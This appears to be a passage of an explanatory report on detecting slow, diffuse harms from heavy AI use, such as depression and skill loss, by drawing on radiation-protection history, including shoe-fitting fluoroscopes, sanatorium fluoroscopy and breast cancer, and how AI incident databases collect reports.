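# Detecting slow, diffuse harms from widely used AI with methods from radiation protection

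## Slow, diffuse harms and the radiation terms needed to discuss them

A slow, diffuse harm appears long after exposure to its cause, is spread thinly over many people, and leaves no mark that identifies its cause in any single victim. Cancer caused by low doses of radiation is one example. Heavy use of artificial intelligence (AI) may cause others, such as a slight rise in depression or a gradual loss of the skills that people hand over to a chatbot. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) lists the effects of chronic AI use on depression and cognition among unanswered public health questions.

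Radiation protection, the discipline that measures and limits people's exposure to X-rays and radioactive material, is a useful comparison because it has dealt with slow, diffuse harms for about a century. Its practitioners had to record how much radiation each person received and then wait decades to learn the effects, and regulators had to set limits in the meantime. People who monitor AI are at an early stage of the same problem.

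Unlike stray radiation, which benefits nobody, people use AI because it helps them. Parikh and colleagues mention patients who use it to understand medical terms, chatbots that offer mental health support to people who otherwise get little, and software that helps emergency departments decide whom to treat first. Medical X-rays are a closer comparison, since the patient benefits from the exposure.

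### Why ordinary monitoring misses such harms

Developers evaluate AI systems before release, and researchers run experiments in which people use a chatbot for a set task and answer questions soon afterwards. These experiments can reveal a mechanism, but Parikh and colleagues liken them to "studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory". Neither kind of test lasts long enough to detect a harm that takes five years to develop, however careful the testers are. By the time the harm appears, the developer has probably replaced the model that people were using.

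Incident reporting tends to miss harms spread thinly across many people, because it depends on somebody noticing something unusual. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) repeat a question from earlier researchers: how can a reporting system capture a harm that falls on thousands of people and may be invisible in each of them? When a common complaint becomes five per cent more common, no single case looks unusual, and somebody has to compare rates between large groups to detect the increase.

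A doctor cannot tell whether radiation caused a particular patient's tumour because, as Muller explains in *Attributing health effects and inferring risks at low doses*, nobody has found a biomarker (a measurable sign in the body) that shows which agent caused a given cancer. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, or RERF (2017), which follows the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, counted 7,851 cancers between 1958 and 1998 among survivors who had received at least a small dose. It attributes 850 of these cancers to radiation but cannot identify which ones.

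### A burn and a cancer from the same X-rays

A fluoroscope is an X-ray machine that shows doctors live images of the inside of a patient's body during procedures such as threading a tube into the heart. A long procedure can injure the patient in two different ways.

One is a burn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the typical doses in a notice to doctors, *Avoidance of Serious X-Ray-Induced Skin Injuries to Patients During Fluoroscopically-Guided Procedures* (1994). The main reddening of the skin appears about ten days after a dose of 6 gray, a unit of absorbed energy. A fluoroscopy machine delivers that dose to one patch of skin in five hours at its usual rate, or in half an hour on a high setting. A dose of 18 gray kills the skin, but this takes more than ten weeks.

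Radiation specialists call such an injury a tissue reaction. It occurs when radiation kills or disables so many cells that the tissue is visibly damaged. The injury therefore appears only above a threshold dose, and beyond that, a higher dose makes it worse. ICRPaedia's *Effects of Exposure*, from the reference site of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), puts the thresholds for all such effects above 0.1 gray, and most of them far above.

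The burn appears weeks late, but it meets neither of the other two conditions. One patient has a serious wound where the beam entered, and a doctor who knows about the procedure can connect the two. But the FDA pointed out that the physician who ran the procedure may have no further contact with the patient, and Image Wisely, a joint initiative of American imaging societies, reports that doctors often misdiagnose these injuries and sometimes treat them wrongly for months or years. Better follow-up solves that problem because the injury is visible on the skin.

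Now suppose that the patient also develops cancer fifteen years later. The FDA notice mentioned this risk too, especially for children and young adults, who have decades of life ahead in which a cancer can develop. Cancer starts from damage to a single cell. It is a stochastic effect, which ICRPaedia's *Stochastic effect* defines as one that becomes more frequent, but not more severe, as the dose rises. A cancer caused by the X-rays would be a slow, diffuse harm in the full sense. Closer follow-up of this patient would not show whether the X-rays contributed, because the tumour looks like any other and many people who never had the procedure develop one.

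### Units of dose

Radiation specialists use several units, partly because they measure different things and partly because the United States kept the older ones.

| Unit | What it measures | Rough conversion for X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Roentgen (R) | Electric charge that the rays set free in air | 1 R ≈ 0.01 Gy |
| Gray (Gy) | Energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue (1 joule per kilogram) | 1 Gy = 100 rad |
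| Sievert (Sv) | Absorbed dose, weighted for the harm it is likely to do | 1 Sv = 100 rem |
| Rem | The same quantity as the sievert, in the older system | 1 rem = 0.01 Sv |

For X-rays and gamma rays, the Health Physics Society's *Radiation Dose Units* treats one roentgen, one rad (the older unit of absorbed dose) and one rem as equal for practical purposes. Most doses are small, so people quote them in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 mSv, according to the CDC's *Measuring Radiation*.

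Specialists assess cancer risk using the effective dose, measured in sieverts, which accounts for which tissues the radiation reached and how sensitive they are. A dose of 6 gray to a patch of skin is therefore not equivalent to 6 sieverts for the whole person, and the skin doses in the FDA notice are not directly comparable to the doses in cancer studies.

### How cancer risk depends on time and dose

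Latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of the harm. Much of what specialists know about it comes from RERF's Life Span Study, which has followed about 94,000 survivors of the atomic bombs and 27,000 unexposed residents of the two cities, identified through a census in 1950. RERF found that leukaemia began to increase two or three years after the bombs and peaked after five to ten. Other cancers began to increase only after about ten years, and the excess has kept rising since. According to RERF's *Late Effects on Survivors*, the delay occurs because a cell and its descendants must collect several mutations before disease results, which usually takes many years. A study that ended eight years after the bombs would have found the increase in leukaemia but missed nearly all the other harms.

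A dose-response relationship describes how the frequency or severity of a harm changes with dose. Among the survivors, cancer risk rises in direct proportion to dose above roughly 100 to 200 mSv. Regulators assume that the straight line continues down to zero, but a review by McLean, Adlen and colleagues (2017), *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects*, shows that several curves of different shapes fit the low-dose data about equally well. For AI, even the direction of the relationship is uncertain. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use might improve health and extreme use damage it, in which case the curve would change direction as use increased.

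To express the size of an effect, epidemiologists divide the rate of a disease among exposed people by the rate among comparable unexposed people. The result is the relative risk. Subtracting one gives the excess relative risk, the part that the exposure has added:

relative risk = rate among exposed ÷ rate among unexposed

excess relative risk = relative risk − 1

RERF estimates that people who received 1 Sv at age 30 have about 1.5 times the usual risk of dying from a solid cancer (any cancer except leukaemia) at age 70. The relative risk is 1.5 and the excess relative risk is 0.5. If the excess relative risk is proportional to dose even at low doses, 100 mSv, a tenth of the dose, gives a relative risk of 1.05, and 10 mSv gives 1.005.

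The number of deaths radiation causes from a disease depends both on how much it raises the risk and on how common the disease is. McLean and colleagues report that at 1 gray, the risk of dying from leukaemia is four times the usual one, while the risk for solid cancers rises by 50 per cent. But leukaemia is rare. Of the deaths in the Life Span Study up to 2003, researchers attribute about 105 from leukaemia to radiation, and five times as many, about 525, from solid cancers, because solid cancers are more common.

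Effects at low doses are also hard to detect because cancer is already common. In a widely accepted illustration given by McLean and colleagues, if 100 people each received 100 mSv, the equivalent of a thousand chest X-rays, about one of them would develop cancer from that dose in their lifetime, and about 42 would develop cancer from other causes. Researchers also have no completely unexposed comparison group, because natural sources give everyone a dose, averaging 2.4 mSv a year worldwide. They mostly compare people who received more radiation with people who received less.

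### Two harms from a chatbot

The same contrast is possible with AI. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. Bromide poisoning is rare today, and the blood level left little doubt about what had made him ill.

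One man became gravely ill within months, so this case lacks both the delay and the spread required by the definition of a slow, diffuse harm. The third property is less clear-cut. The blood test identified bromide but could not show whether ChatGPT was involved. His doctors never saw the conversation and had only his own account of it, which he gave after treatment had cleared his mind enough for him to explain. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning, which makes his account plausible but does not prove it.

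Depression would look different. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people use chatbots heavily and 5 per cent of them would become depressed in a given year anyway, which makes 500,000 cases. If heavy use raises the risk by a twentieth, there are 525,000. The relative risk is 1.05, the same as RERF's projection for 100 mSv of radiation. The extra 25,000 cases are enough to matter, but a psychiatrist who treats 21 depressed heavy chatbot users will see, on average, only one additional case. Nothing in the illness shows which patient that is, and neither the psychiatrist nor the patient has particular reason to file a report.

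Loss of skill is even harder to detect than depression, which doctors diagnose and record. No clinic counts the people who have become worse at drafting a letter or checking a calculation, and many of them would not notice it themselves while they had a chatbot to use.

### What post-deployment monitoring of AI consists of today

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting information on how an AI system is used, and with what effects, after its release. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the results, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, into six categories of monitoring:

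- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its infrastructure gives steady service
- human factors, which cover how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale impacts, including whether the system promotes "human flourishing"

A slow, diffuse harm belongs mainly under large-scale impacts, where the field has little to offer so far. Rao and colleagues found no settled measures of benefit to people and no established way to connect incident logs with effects on a population. They note that detecting "delayed and diffuse impacts" may require long-term tracking, and they list the burden of that tracking among the barriers. To keep their task manageable, they covered only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, leaving out societal indicators and broader economic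 trends. That boundary is reasonable for engineers, but it excludes statistics such as a country's rate of depression, where a slow, diffuse harm would first become visible.

Two years earlier, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) set out a broader scheme with three kinds of information. Integration and model usage information covers which businesses build a model into their products and how much each sector or region uses it. The companies that host models on their servers usually hold this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a finished product, as recorded in chat logs, for example, and is usually held by the company that makes the application. Impact and incident information covers what happens to people and society afterwards, and comes from incident reports, surveys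 of affected groups, and indicators such as employment rates.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses these three categories, and adds that both NIST's profile for generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for monitoring after release. Stein and colleagues mainly wanted governments to link the three, so that a change in people's lives could be traced to a change in AI use. Much of the usage data they suggest requesting consists of totals, such as use by sector or region. With totals, an analyst can check whether regions that use more AI fare differently, but cannot tell whether the people who became depressed were the ones who used the chatbot.

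Answering that question requires data on both chatbot use and later health for the same people. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression, record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count how many develop a depressive episode. Companies' own logs cannot replace such a study because they leave out people who don't use the product and usually contain nothing about users' later health.

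Some newer proposals do aim at slow harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls for continuous monitoring of dependency and skill displacement, with separate baselines for users at different stages of development. Longer sessions might reflect healthy interest among adults but growing dependency among adolescents, and an average over all users would hide the difference. The proposal's alarm rule is less well suited to slow harms because it prioritizes severe incidents over large numbers of minor ones. A slight rise in depression across millions of users would reach the monitors as many unremarkable cases and might never trigger an alarm.

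## How the risks of fluoroscopes were recognised

From the 1920s to the 1950s, shoe shops used fluoroscopes to check the fit of shoes, and tuberculosis sanatoria used them to look at patients' lungs. The machines delivered X-rays at similar rates, and many people in both places were exposed repeatedly. Researchers eventually showed that the sanatorium machines had caused breast cancer. Nobody knows whether the shoe-shop machines caused cancer among customers, and probably nobody ever will, because the shops kept no record of who had used them.

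### X-rays for fitting shoes

Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, built a fluoroscope during the First World War to examine soldiers' feet without removing their boots. He showed a version for shops at a shoe retailers' convention in 1920, according to *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, a page from the museum collection of Oak Ridge Associated Universities. The customer stood with both feet in an opening at the bottom of a wooden cabinet, separated from the X-ray tube below by one millimetre of aluminium. The customer, a parent and the salesperson could all see the bones of the feet inside the shoes through three viewing ports. A timer limited each exposure to between 5 and 45 seconds, most often 20. By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 machines in the United States, 3,000 in the United Kingdom and 1,000 in Canada.

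Shoe-fitting fluoroscopes did little for customers. The Henry Ford museum's article *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope* (2025) cites a former shoe clerk who said in the 1990s that the machine had not helped him find the right size, and that he knew no salesperson who felt it had. It did help to sell shoes. Children loved it, and staff often recommended a new X-ray every year or even every quarter.

Doctors already knew that X-rays could kill when shoe shops began using fluoroscopes. Several of the scientists who first worked with X-rays had died painful and well-publicised deaths, according to the history website Wisconsin 101. But nobody published data on radiation exposure in shoe shops until the late 1940s, after the machines had been in use for more than 25 years.

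### What the surveys of 1948 and 1949 measured

The first systematic survey, in Detroit in 1948, covered 43 machines (Braceworks, *When x-rays were all the rage, a trip to the shoe store*, 2022). According to *Baring the Sole* (Duffin and Hayter, 2000), the standard history of the device, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two papers in September 1949. Williams reported measurements of twelve machines, and Hempelmann set out the dangers. ORAU gives the results, along with Moeller's later summary of measurements from the late 1940s. The results compare as follows when converted to a typical viewing of 20 seconds:

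| Measurements | Rate at the feet | Dose to the feet in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit survey, 1948 | 16 to 75 R per minute | about 5 to 25 R |
| Williams, 1949 | 0.5 to 5.8 R per second | 10 to 116 R |
| Moeller's summary, 1996 | not given | 7 to 14 R |

The usual dose was around 10 R, or 0.1 gray, but the worst machine that Williams measured gave more than ten times the dose of the best. An industry standard had allowed up to 2 R in five seconds since 1946, but more than 60 per cent of the machines that inspectors examined exceeded that limit.

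Feet are relatively resistant to radiation-induced cancer, so the smaller doses higher up the body matter more. Moeller put the dose to the pelvis at 30 to 170 millirem per viewing, or 0.3 to 1.7 mSv. Twelve viewings in a year, the most the 1946 standard permitted for a child, would have given the pelvis 4 to 20 mSv, up to about eight times the usual yearly dose from natural sources. Other people in the shop were also exposed, as Williams found more than 100 milliroentgens per hour ten feet in front of the cabinet while it was running.

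All of this evidence was about dose. The surveyors had measured the machines and inferred the danger from what scientists already knew about X-rays, but nobody in 1949 had found a group of harmed customers.

### The injuries that people noticed

ORAU describes two injuries. Both were tissue reactions, and neither victim was a customer. A saleswoman developed dermatitis of the hands after using a machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years, putting her hands into the beam to squeeze the shoe. Assuming 250 working days a year, she did this 25,000 to 50,000 times. A shoe model had a radiation burn so severe that surgeons amputated her leg.

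Fluoroscopes used carelessly in other workplaces caused similar injuries. The Henry Ford mentions 57 workers at a California shipyard who suffered mutilating injuries from the first-aid station's fluoroscope between 1941 and 1943. An employer or doctor would almost certainly have noticed so many injuries at one workplace.

ORAU knows of no reported injury to a shoe shop customer. This is unsurprising, because each viewing gave 0.07 to 0.14 gray and skin reddens at 6 gray. A customer would have needed between 40 and 90 viewings in quick succession to reach that dose, though six would have been enough on the worst of Williams's machines. A few customers may well have had burns, but by the time the redness appeared, a parent had little reason to connect it with the shoe shop.

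Other accounts are less definite. Healio's *The shoe-fitting fluoroscope* (2008), an article on a medical news site, refers to case reports of burns and of stunted bone and cartilage, but does not make clear whether the patients were customers or staff. According to The Henry Ford, Los Angeles health officers blamed the machines in 1950 for abnormal bone growth in children. These accounts are good evidence that officials were worried, but neither gives a number of children or describes a case, so the evidence that customers were injured is weak.

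Retailers denied in the newspapers that the machines could do harm, and argued that the machines protected feet from badly fitting shoes. Manufacturers advertised the same benefit. One advertisement from the late 1940s for the Adrian, a leading American model, promised parents better "foot health" and cited the machine's compliance with the 1946 standard and a seal of commendation from *Parents' Magazine*. In Los Angeles, shop owners said that they kept their machines because parents demanded them. The industry could also point out, correctly, that no customer was known to have been hurt. Critics found this hard to answer because the harm they had most reason to expect among customers was cancer, which would appear decades later in people whose doctors did not know that a shoe shop had X-rayed them.

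### Why nobody could follow up the customers

To find out whether shoe-fitting fluoroscopes caused cancer, an investigator would have needed a list of people who had used them, an estimate of each person's dose, and information on their health many years later. Death certificates and hospital files could have supplied the health information, but there was never a list of users or an estimate of their doses, because shops recorded at most the sale of the shoes.

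Asking adults what they remembered would not have filled the gap. Someone may remember the machine clearly but not know how often the salesperson pressed the button, or whether the shop had one of the better machines or one of the worst. A person with a tumour on the foot also has more reason than a healthy person of the same age to think back to childhood shoe shopping, so the machines would look more dangerous than they were.

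National cancer statistics would not have helped either, because the machines were in shops all over the country, which left few places without them for comparison, and the expected effect was small. If childhood shoe fittings gave each person the equivalent of 20 mSv to the whole body, then by McLean and colleagues' rule of thumb, 500 people would have had 211 cancers instead of 210.

A few possible injuries to customers came to light long afterwards. *Squamous Cell Carcinoma (SCC) and Chronic Radiation Dermatitis* (Yue, Lombardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient with skin cancer of the feet who had used a shoe-fitting fluoroscope in childhood. The patient also had radiation dermatitis on the feet, which is much more direct evidence of X-ray exposure than the tumour, and the doctors thought it likely that the machine had contributed. The case is some evidence against the claim that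 the machines injured no customers, but it cannot be used to estimate a rate of injury, because nobody knows how many people used the machines as heavily as this patient had.

The question was still unsettled when the machines disappeared. Wisconsin 101 attributes their decline mainly to marketing, because once customers had heard about the danger, a fluoroscope was more likely to deter them than attract them. ORAU also mentions pressure from insurers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never banned the machines, although some histories refer to a ban in 1953. *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'* (2017), a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie on an account by the agency's historian, explains that the FDA had no authority over such devices until 1971 and never acted against them. By 1970, 33 states had banned the machines.

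### One patient with damaged skin

In about 1961, a woman came to a hospital in Halifax, Nova Scotia, with a fast-growing tumour in her right breast. The skin over her chest showed marked radiation damage. *Breast Cancer Following Multiple Fluoroscopies* (Mackenzie, 1965) reports what she told the surgeons when they asked about the damage.

She had had tuberculosis in both lungs 14 or 15 years earlier. The standard treatment was artificial pneumothorax, in which a doctor let air into the space around a lung so that the lung collapsed and could rest. The body gradually absorbed the air, so the doctor had to refill the space, at first about once a week and later once or twice a month, often for years. Before each refill, and usually afterwards, the doctor checked the lung with a fluoroscope. This patient was treated for 46 months, and her sanatorium records showed at least 200 fluoroscopies.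 Mackenzie judged from the state of her skin that she had received at least 4,000 roentgens.

The way doctors carried out the examination increased the dose to the breasts. Many stood behind the patient and had her face the X-ray tube, with her breasts close to the source. This meant that she coughed away from the doctor and that her heart appeared the same way round as on an ordinary chest film. Manufacturers or supervisors had strongly advised a low current and no more than ten seconds per examination, but busy doctors whose eyes had not adjusted to the dark apparently often exceeded both.

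The damaged skin, a visible tissue reaction characteristic of radiation, led the surgeons to ask about the woman's past. The tumour alone would have given them no reason to ask. Of the 39 other women with breast cancer and a history of pneumothorax whom Mackenzie later found, he mentions skin changes in only three. Doctors had used the treatment in North America since the 1920s, and some cancers must have appeared among the earlier patients, but a surgeon who saw one such woman every few years would have seen nothing to connect the cases.

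### The search for similar cases

Mackenzie next looked for other women with breast cancer who had spent more than a month in hospital with known or suspected tuberculosis. He questioned new patients at the Nova Scotia Tumour Clinic and former patients who returned for review, took referrals from colleagues, and checked the files of women who had died. He then requested treatment details from the sanatoria. He found 50 women, 40 of whom had been treated with artificial pneumothorax.

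The figure of 40 out of 50 doesn't show that fluoroscopy was dangerous. If most women in sanatoria had received the treatment, most of those who later developed breast cancer would have received it too, whatever caused their cancer. Mackenzie therefore looked within the cases for signs that fluoroscopy had caused the cancers.

If X-rays were responsible, the tumours should have appeared where the beam was strongest. Doctors had collapsed only one lung in 26 of the women. The cancer was in the breast on the treated side in 15 of them, on the other side in nine, and in both breasts in two, a pattern that could easily have arisen by chance. The position of the tumour within the breast was more informative. Breast cancers usually develop in the outer half, but about three-quarters of these were in the centre or inner half, where the beam tended to point.

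The women had also developed cancer young. Thirty-five of the 40 (88 per cent) were under 50 at the time, compared with 37 per cent of all breast cancer patients at the clinic. This difference was highly statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence against fluoroscopy than it looks. Most of the women had been treated in their twenties and thirties, and many had not yet reached old age when Mackenzie looked for cases, so he could not have found many older ones even if fluoroscopy had been harmless.

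### Thirteen cancers against one

Mackenzie still needed a denominator, which he got from one sanatorium's admission records. He took all 877 women admitted between 1940 and 1949 for their first treatment of this form of tuberculosis, grouped them by treatment, and looked for later breast cancers.

| Treatment | Women | Breast cancers found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax maintained, with repeated fluoroscopy | 271 | 13 | 4.8% |
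| No pneumothorax | 510 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Pneumothorax abandoned within four weeks | 96 | not given separately | – |

Dividing 4.8 by 0.2 gives a relative risk of about 24, far above anything in the Life Span Study of atomic bomb survivors. The figure is unreliable because the comparison group had only one case, and a second would have halved it.

Mackenzie quotes rates from three other Canadian provinces of between 32 and 65 breast cancers per 100,000 women a year. At those rates, 510 women followed for 20 years should have had between three and seven cancers, but he found one. Some of the women had probably died of tuberculosis, and he may have missed others who had moved away or whose cancer was treated elsewhere. Among the 271 women who had repeated fluoroscopy, the same rates predict about two to four cancers. He found 13, which is still roughly four to seven times as many as expected,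 though this relative risk is much smaller than 24.

The 13 cancers had appeared between 8 and 20 years after the treatment, with a median of 15. These times partly reflect when Mackenzie did the study. He submitted the paper in 1964, when even a woman who had entered the sanatorium in 1940 had been under observation for only 24 years, so he could not have seen any cancers that took 30 years to appear.

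### The explanations that Mackenzie considered

He considered two explanations other than radiation. The first was that tuberculosis itself made breast cancer more likely. He objected that there was no known way it could, that such an effect would probably show up in other organs too, and that it should have affected all tuberculosis patients equally, whereas the excess cancers were confined to those who had been examined with a fluoroscope. The second was coincidence, which he could not completely rule out. He thought the numbers made it unlikely, and he cited experiments in which irradiated mice developed more mammary tumours than untreated ones.

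Another possible explanation, which he did not discuss, is confounding. Doctors chose which patients to give a pneumothorax, and the women they chose may have differed from the others in age, general health or how long they survived. Any such difference could produce a false association between the treatment and cancer. A comparison of two groups cannot easily exclude this, but knowing each woman's dose helps, because if radiation caused the cancers, they should be more common at higher doses.

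Mackenzie considered it impossible to assess accurately how much radiation any individual woman had received. But he had a hospital physicist measure a fluoroscope of the type the sanatoria had used. At a common setting, it gave 22 roentgens a minute with a filter and at least 55 without. Those rates fall within the range that surveyors had found on the Detroit shoe-fitting machines.

### The Canadian cohort

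Later researchers attempted this on a much larger scale. They assembled a cohort, a group that researchers identify at the outset and then follow, from the treatment records of all 46 Canadian institutions that had treated tuberculosis between 1930 and 1952. According to *Radiation-associated circulatory disease mortality in a pooled analysis of 77,275 patients* (Tran, Zablotska and colleagues, 2017), a computer first matched the records of patients who had been in more than one institution, which left 92,707 people. It then matched those people with the national register of deaths, a technique known as record linkage. The register gave causes of death only from 1950, so the researchers left out anyone not known to be alive at the start of that year.

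The dose estimates were based on the number of fluoroscopies, information on how doctors typically carried them out, and measurements with phantoms, which are models that stand in for a patient's body. A typical examination lasted about 15 seconds and gave a dose of 0.01 to 0.1 gray.

*Mortality from breast cancer after irradiation during fluoroscopic examinations* (Miller and colleagues, 1989) analysed the 31,710 women in this cohort. About a quarter had received 10 centigray (0.1 gray) or more to the breast. Their risk of dying from breast cancer was 1.36 times that of women who had received less (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.67). The risk appeared to rise linearly with dose and was greatest for girls exposed at ages 10 to 14. It peaked about 25 to 34 years after the first exposure, later than Mackenzie could have observed.

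A relative risk of 1.36 is far below Mackenzie's 24, or even the more cautious four to seven. The results are not quite comparable, because Miller and colleagues counted deaths rather than diagnoses and included women with small doses in their comparison group. But a risk of this size is much harder to notice. There were 136 deaths for every 100 expected, and the patients were being treated by many different doctors across the country. Researchers needed tens of thousands of records to detect the increase reliably.

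In *Breast cancer mortality between 1950 and 1987*, Howe and McLaughlin (1996) extended the follow-up by seven years. Among 31,917 women they counted 688 deaths from breast cancer and again found a strong linear increase with dose. The excess relative risk was roughly constant from 5 to 39 years after exposure and may have declined after that. They also compared the women with the survivors of the atomic bombs and found the results reasonably consistent. Sicker patients probably had longer treatment and so more fluoroscopies, so the apparent effect of dose could have reflected the severity of the tuberculosis. The comparison addresses this confounding better than the size of the cohort does, because the bomb survivors' exposure had nothing to do with tuberculosis and their breast cancer risk rose with dose in much the same way. Howe and McLaughlin combined the two sets of data in a formula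 for risk by dose and age, which can also be used to estimate how likely it is that radiation caused a particular woman's cancer.

Women who had received very high doses in Nova Scotia, the province where Mackenzie worked, had a much greater excess relative risk per sievert than women elsewhere, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Higher doses alone do not explain this, since the risk is already divided by the dose. Underestimated doses would explain it, because dividing by too small a dose makes the risk per sievert too large. Mackenzie's account of patients facing the tube, at currents and exposure times above the recommended ones, makes this plausible, but the doses are too uncertain to prove it. Whatever the reason, the effect was easiest to see in the province where Mackenzie happened to look, and an equally curious surgeon in a province with a lower risk might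 have found nothing remarkable.

### Records that sanatoria kept for other reasons

Sanatorium staff recorded each refill to manage the treatment, not to study cancer. Mackenzie could count fluoroscopies from these records only because he knew that every refill had come with at least one. He thanked the superintendent and the medical librarian of the Nova Scotia Sanatorium, without whose help he could not have traced many of the cases. Government offices had registered deaths for legal and statistical purposes. Detection depended on both sets of records surviving for decades and containing enough detail to identify the same woman in each.

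Such records also lack information that the original staff did not need. Kocher, Apostoaei and colleagues (2020), in *Organ Doses from Chest Radiographs in Tuberculosis Patients in Canada*, tried to add the doses from ordinary chest X-ray films, which averaged 21 per patient. The files gave the total number of films and the patient's age and year of admission, but no machine settings and nothing about X-rays before or after the stay in the sanatorium. Kocher and colleagues therefore reconstructed an average dose from old manuals and published surveys, and estimated that for adults it could be wrong by a factor of two or three. A film gave about a hundredth of the dose of a fluoroscopy, so the error matters little for most of the patients who had both, but more than half of the patients with films had no fluoroscopy.

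Researchers later used the records for studies that nobody had planned. Tran and colleagues examined deaths from heart and circulatory disease by combining the Canadian patients with 13,568 from 12 Massachusetts hospitals, whom an earlier team had traced through death indexes, relatives, motor vehicle departments and credit bureaus. Among patients who had received less than 0.5 gray, the excess relative risk was 0.246 per gray. At this group's average lung dose of 0.18 gray, that is a relative risk of about 1.04, close to the hypothetical 1.05 for depression among heavy chatbot users in the previous section. Reaching this result took 10,209 deaths, and it is still fragile. Over the full range of doses, risk fell as dose rose, perhaps because other causes killed the most heavily exposed patients first. The records also had little information on diabetes, obesity or blood pressure.

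### A decade after the treatment had ended

Doctors had all but abandoned artificial pneumothorax by 1955 because drugs introduced around 1950 treated tuberculosis better. Nobody had yet reported that the fluoroscopy used with it was causing breast cancer. Mackenzie published his findings in 1965, and Miller and colleagues published theirs in 1989. Without the drugs, doctors would presumably have gone on using the fluoroscope until at least the mid-1960s, and each year they would have exposed more women who would develop cancer decades later.

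The discovery could still be of some use to the patients. A woman who first had fluoroscopy in 1945 would have reached the period of highest excess risk between 1970 and 1979, so a doctor who had read Mackenzie's paper had reason to examine her more closely. Miller and colleagues also used the cohort to assess mammography, a newer use of X-rays that screens healthy women for breast cancer. They estimated that a dose of 1 centigray at age 40 would cause 42 additional breast cancer deaths per million women, and concluded that even a small benefit from screening would outweigh that risk.

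The result could carry over from one machine to another because both deliver X-rays and the breast dose can be expressed in the same unit. There is not yet a common unit for comparing chatbots.

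## First signals from case reports and incident databases

The woman with damaged skin at the Halifax hospital gave Mackenzie a reason to look for similar cases, although her case alone proved nothing about fluoroscopes. Drug safety specialists call this a signal, meaning information that suggests a product may cause a harm that was unknown or only partly known. A signal justifies an investigation, but many signals turn out to be false alarms, and regulators usually want more evidence before they restrict a product.

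### When a few cases are enough

A few case reports can supply a signal if the harm is very rare. In 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the sedative thalidomide to babies born with severely shortened limbs, a defect that most doctors had rarely seen. An unusual feature of a case can also point to the cause, as did the bromide in the blood of the man who had replaced his table salt. Timing helps too, since a rash that appears within an hour of the first dose of a drug is unlikely to be a coincidence.

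A chatbot's conversation log can supply some of this evidence. If a chatbot advises someone to stop taking a medicine and the person falls ill a week later, the log shows the advice and its date.

Depression after years of heavy chatbot use has none of these features. Suppose a clinic normally diagnoses 400 new cases a year. Chance alone moves that number up or down by about 20 (the square root of 400) in a typical year. If all the clinic's patients became heavy users and their risk rose by 5%, the expected number would be 420, which is within the ordinary variation. By contrast, if the clinic normally sees a rare disease once in ten years and then sees four cases in one year, the odds against this by chance are about 250,000 to one.

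The rise in depression would be easier to detect across a whole country. With 500,000 cases expected, chance would shift the count by only about 700 either way, so 25,000 extra cases would be obvious. But an economic downturn or a change in how doctors diagnose depression could equally explain them.

### How AI incidents reach a database

Two public databases collect reports of harm from AI, and both depend mainly on news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works.

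The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom submit articles they have read about incidents. Editors then group the reports that concern the same event. By 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84 per cent of them, so the contents depend heavily on what a few people happen to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. It takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated stories. It lists many more entries, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but it also contains more duplicates. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries, and the monitor often includes general stories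 about a type of harm.

People can also complain directly to a company. The incident index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, includes the notices that online platforms receive under the EU's Digital Services Act. However, several users may report the same thing, and the published figures do not show which notices led to action. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends a system in which developers and users would report failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour in a structured form. Similar systems exist in other fields, and the brief suggests that governments start small and expand.

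Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, somebody has to recognise that AI was involved, and a record has to survive. The record then has to reach a person willing to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of all cases survived each step, one in 64 would end up in the database. A viral chatbot answer or a fatal crash passes easily, but depression among heavy users usually fails at the second step because nobody recognises that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues therefore put slow and diffuse harms among those least likely to be included. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone noticing the pattern.

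### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms reported

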